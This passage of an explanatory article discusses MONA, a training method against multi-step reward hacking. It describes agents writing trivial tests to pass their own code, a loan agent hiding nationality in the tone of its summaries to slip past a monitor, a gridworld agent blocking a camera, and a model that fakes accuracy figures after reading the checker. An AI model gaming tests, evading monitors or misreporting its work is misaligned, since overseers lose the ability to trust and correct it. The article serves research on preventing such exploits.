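| Weak | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 − 1.6 = +0.1 | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 |

Ordinary training reinforces writing weak tests even though the rater prefers thorough ones. These credits are the true advantages under the flawed reward, so a better critic or more data wouldn't help. MONA reinforces writing thorough tests, but it doesn't change the second step, where the agent still earns reward when its code passes whatever tests it wrote.

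Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about incentives. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current step's state, reward and approval.

### The coding experiment

The researchers tested this two-step task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using 649 short Python problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution.

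In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests, each with an input and an expected output. A fixed copy of the model scored each test 1 if the input was valid and the output correct, 0.3 if only one was true, and 0 otherwise. In the second step, the agent's code was scored by the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for passing them, so better tests could hardly make up for a lower score on the code.

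Both methods used the same rewards, with ten training runs each. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted toward the credit for writing the tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote better code, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word, its test inputs were all single words or empty, while the MONA agent also tested sentences and single letters. By about step 500, the ordinary agent often wrote one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. That code was also eight characters shorter, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. Later the agent settled on code that always returned the same value.

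The ordinary agents earned more reward than the MONA agents but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Because both were scored by the same rules, the comparison also shows that scoring each step isn't enough to prevent this exploit if training still adds up the scores.

It is less clear why the MONA agents kept writing varied tests. A trivial test is valid and correct, so it would earn full marks under the rater's instructions. In Daniel Filan's interview *43 - David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Lindner, one of the researchers, says the rater probably also favored more comprehensive tests. The team didn't run a version that rewarded only correctness, but Lindner expects that MONA would not have pushed the agent toward trivial tests in that version either.

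That seems optimistic, because varied tests are harder to get right. The MONA agent wrote one test that expected "hello world" to become "Helo WorlD." If thorough tests scored 0.9 for correctness and trivial ones 1.0, MONA would itself reinforce the trivial tests. The experiment shows that removing the later reward removes one source of pressure toward weak tests, but what the agent learns instead depends on the rater.

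### Other tests, and how far ahead to look

In a second experiment, an agent summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The correct answers in the data depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized the agent for mentioning it. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries and then use the hint. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

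The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent could score twice by first blocking the camera. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA. MONA also corrected an agent that started out always blocking the camera, which suggests that it does more than make the agent less likely to discover the exploit.

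The researchers also used the grid to vary how many steps of later reward counted. When too many counted, the agent blocked the camera. When they added random errors to the overseer's approval, more steps had to count before the agent could do the task at all, which narrowed the safe range. Lindner recalls that around five to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval. But the approval came from a policy that the researchers had trained on the intended reward, so they had to know the right behavior in advance.

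Looking further ahead can also lower the return. Suppose one path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that counts only the next reward takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that counts the next two compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues offer no general guarantee that a shorter horizon prevents a particular kind of exploit.

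One experiment, an auction between two language-model agents, did not work. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried different ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so there was no exploit for MONA to prevent.

### Exchanging one kind of exploit for another

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit into a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected output. The length penalty discouraged this because such programs are long.

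Farquhar and colleagues consider this a good trade. Within a single step, the agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer, and it can't use earlier steps to tamper with the evaluation or reach a situation the overseer doesn't understand. They call this a pragmatic argument, and it depends on how large a step the developer chooses. If one step covers a whole day's work, the agent can carry out a complicated exploit within it. They therefore recommend making steps small enough that the overseer can evaluate each one accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it.

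Lindner points out that common forms of training from human feedback already resemble MONA, because people usually rate one response at a time. Models trained this way can still learn to tell users what they want to hear, which is a single-step exploit.

### The limits of the overseer's foresight

Under MONA, the agent may not learn a useful step if the overseer can't see why it is useful. When the exchange agent looks up the customer, for example, the lookup gets no credit from the successful exchange that follows, so the overseer has to recognize that the agent will need the information. That is easy for a lookup but may be hard for an unusual research idea. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer might not have approved it.

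But the overseer doesn't have to be as good as the agent, because recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of it. If the approval for a step equals the return an expert would earn from that point on, perfect MONA training produces a policy that earns at least as much as the expert. This is one round of improvement over the expert, whereas ordinary training can keep improving on its own results.

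In the loan task, the MONA agent wrote usable summaries although nobody rewarded it for including useful information. Lindner thinks this worked because the applications were short and the agent could repeat everything that seemed relevant. He would expect worse results with long applications and a limit on summary length, unless the overseer also judged whether the summary was complete.

### When approval rewards the exploit

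An agent can also earn approval by making a step look better than it is. MONA does not remove this incentive, because approval is part of the reward the agent maximizes at each step.

A subtler problem arises when the overseer correctly foresees a high reward but not how the agent will get it. Filan raises this possibility, drawing on a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. Suppose an agent proposes an unusual company structure, and the overseer can tell that it will make money but not that the money will come from fraud. The overseer approves the first step because of that money, so MONA reinforces it. An overseer who didn't foresee the profit would just find the structure odd, and one who also foresaw the fraud would reject it. Lindner considers this partial foresight unlikely when a person thinks through the plan, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market, where traders might bet on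 a high reward without the overseer learning why.

The agent may also exploit clues it was not rewarded for leaving. In the loan task, summaries might happen to differ slightly by nationality, and the agent would then earn more reward in the second step by using the difference. Lindner suspects that stronger training could have made this happen.

### Approval based on outcomes

Showing overseers what happens after a step, to improve their forecasts, can bring the exploit back. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan from the agent's summary, and used the result as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to influence the fixed copy, so it didn't need to coordinate with its own later step.

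Suppose the approval in the worked example also includes the average score that the code goes on to earn, which is 0.6 after thorough tests and 1.0 after weak ones. The first step's reward is then 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.7 for weak ones, exactly as in ordinary training. The agent still maximizes only the current step's reward, but that reward now includes the later score.

Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval equals the future return of the best policy under the original reward, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for that reward. They present this as evidence that MONA can perform well, but it also means that MONA will learn an exploit if the best policy under that reward is one. RUDDER's optimal redistribution relies on the same principle to let an agent learn from immediate rewards alone.

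This rules out many of the step scores in earlier sections as a source of approval. Replays from a saved state, estimates of a state's value and labels that count how often a solution ends correctly all depend on outcomes. The better they predict a flawed final score, the more reliably they reward a step that sets up an exploit of that score. The researchers therefore want approval to depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, even though the credit then predicts the score less accurately.

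### Few follow-up studies

MONA seems to have received little independent study so far. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid with the camera. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of episodes. The MONA agent never did this, and it behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of episodes.

Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behavior, another predicted whether it belonged to the exploit, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost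 everything has little opportunity to exploit the reward. The second classifier also needs examples of the exploit, but MONA is meant for exploits that nobody has noticed.

*Code-A1* (2026) addresses weak tests differently, by training one model to write code and another to write tests. When a single model does both and can see the code while writing the tests, it can make the tests trivial, because the reward for passing them makes up for any penalty. *Code-A1* rewards the test writer for valid tests that expose mistakes in the other model's code, so the test writer gains nothing when bad code passes. This works for code because a program can check whether a test exposes a mistake, but many tasks have no such check.

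MONA has not yet been tested in larger, more realistic trials. Lindner said in 2025 that the team had wanted to run some, but training language models over many turns was too difficult when the project began. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still find and fix exploits one at a time.

Some evidence supports this advice. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tools and found exploits in 0 to 13.9 percent of attempts, depending on the model. In one case, a model asked to train a classifier read the checking program, saw that it never opened the submitted file, then made up accuracy figures and submitted an empty file. Simple changes to the environment, such as hiding files that contained answers, reduced exploits by 88 percent without lowering the success rate. But developers can make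 such changes only if they know how the environment can be exploited, and MONA is meant for cases where they don't.
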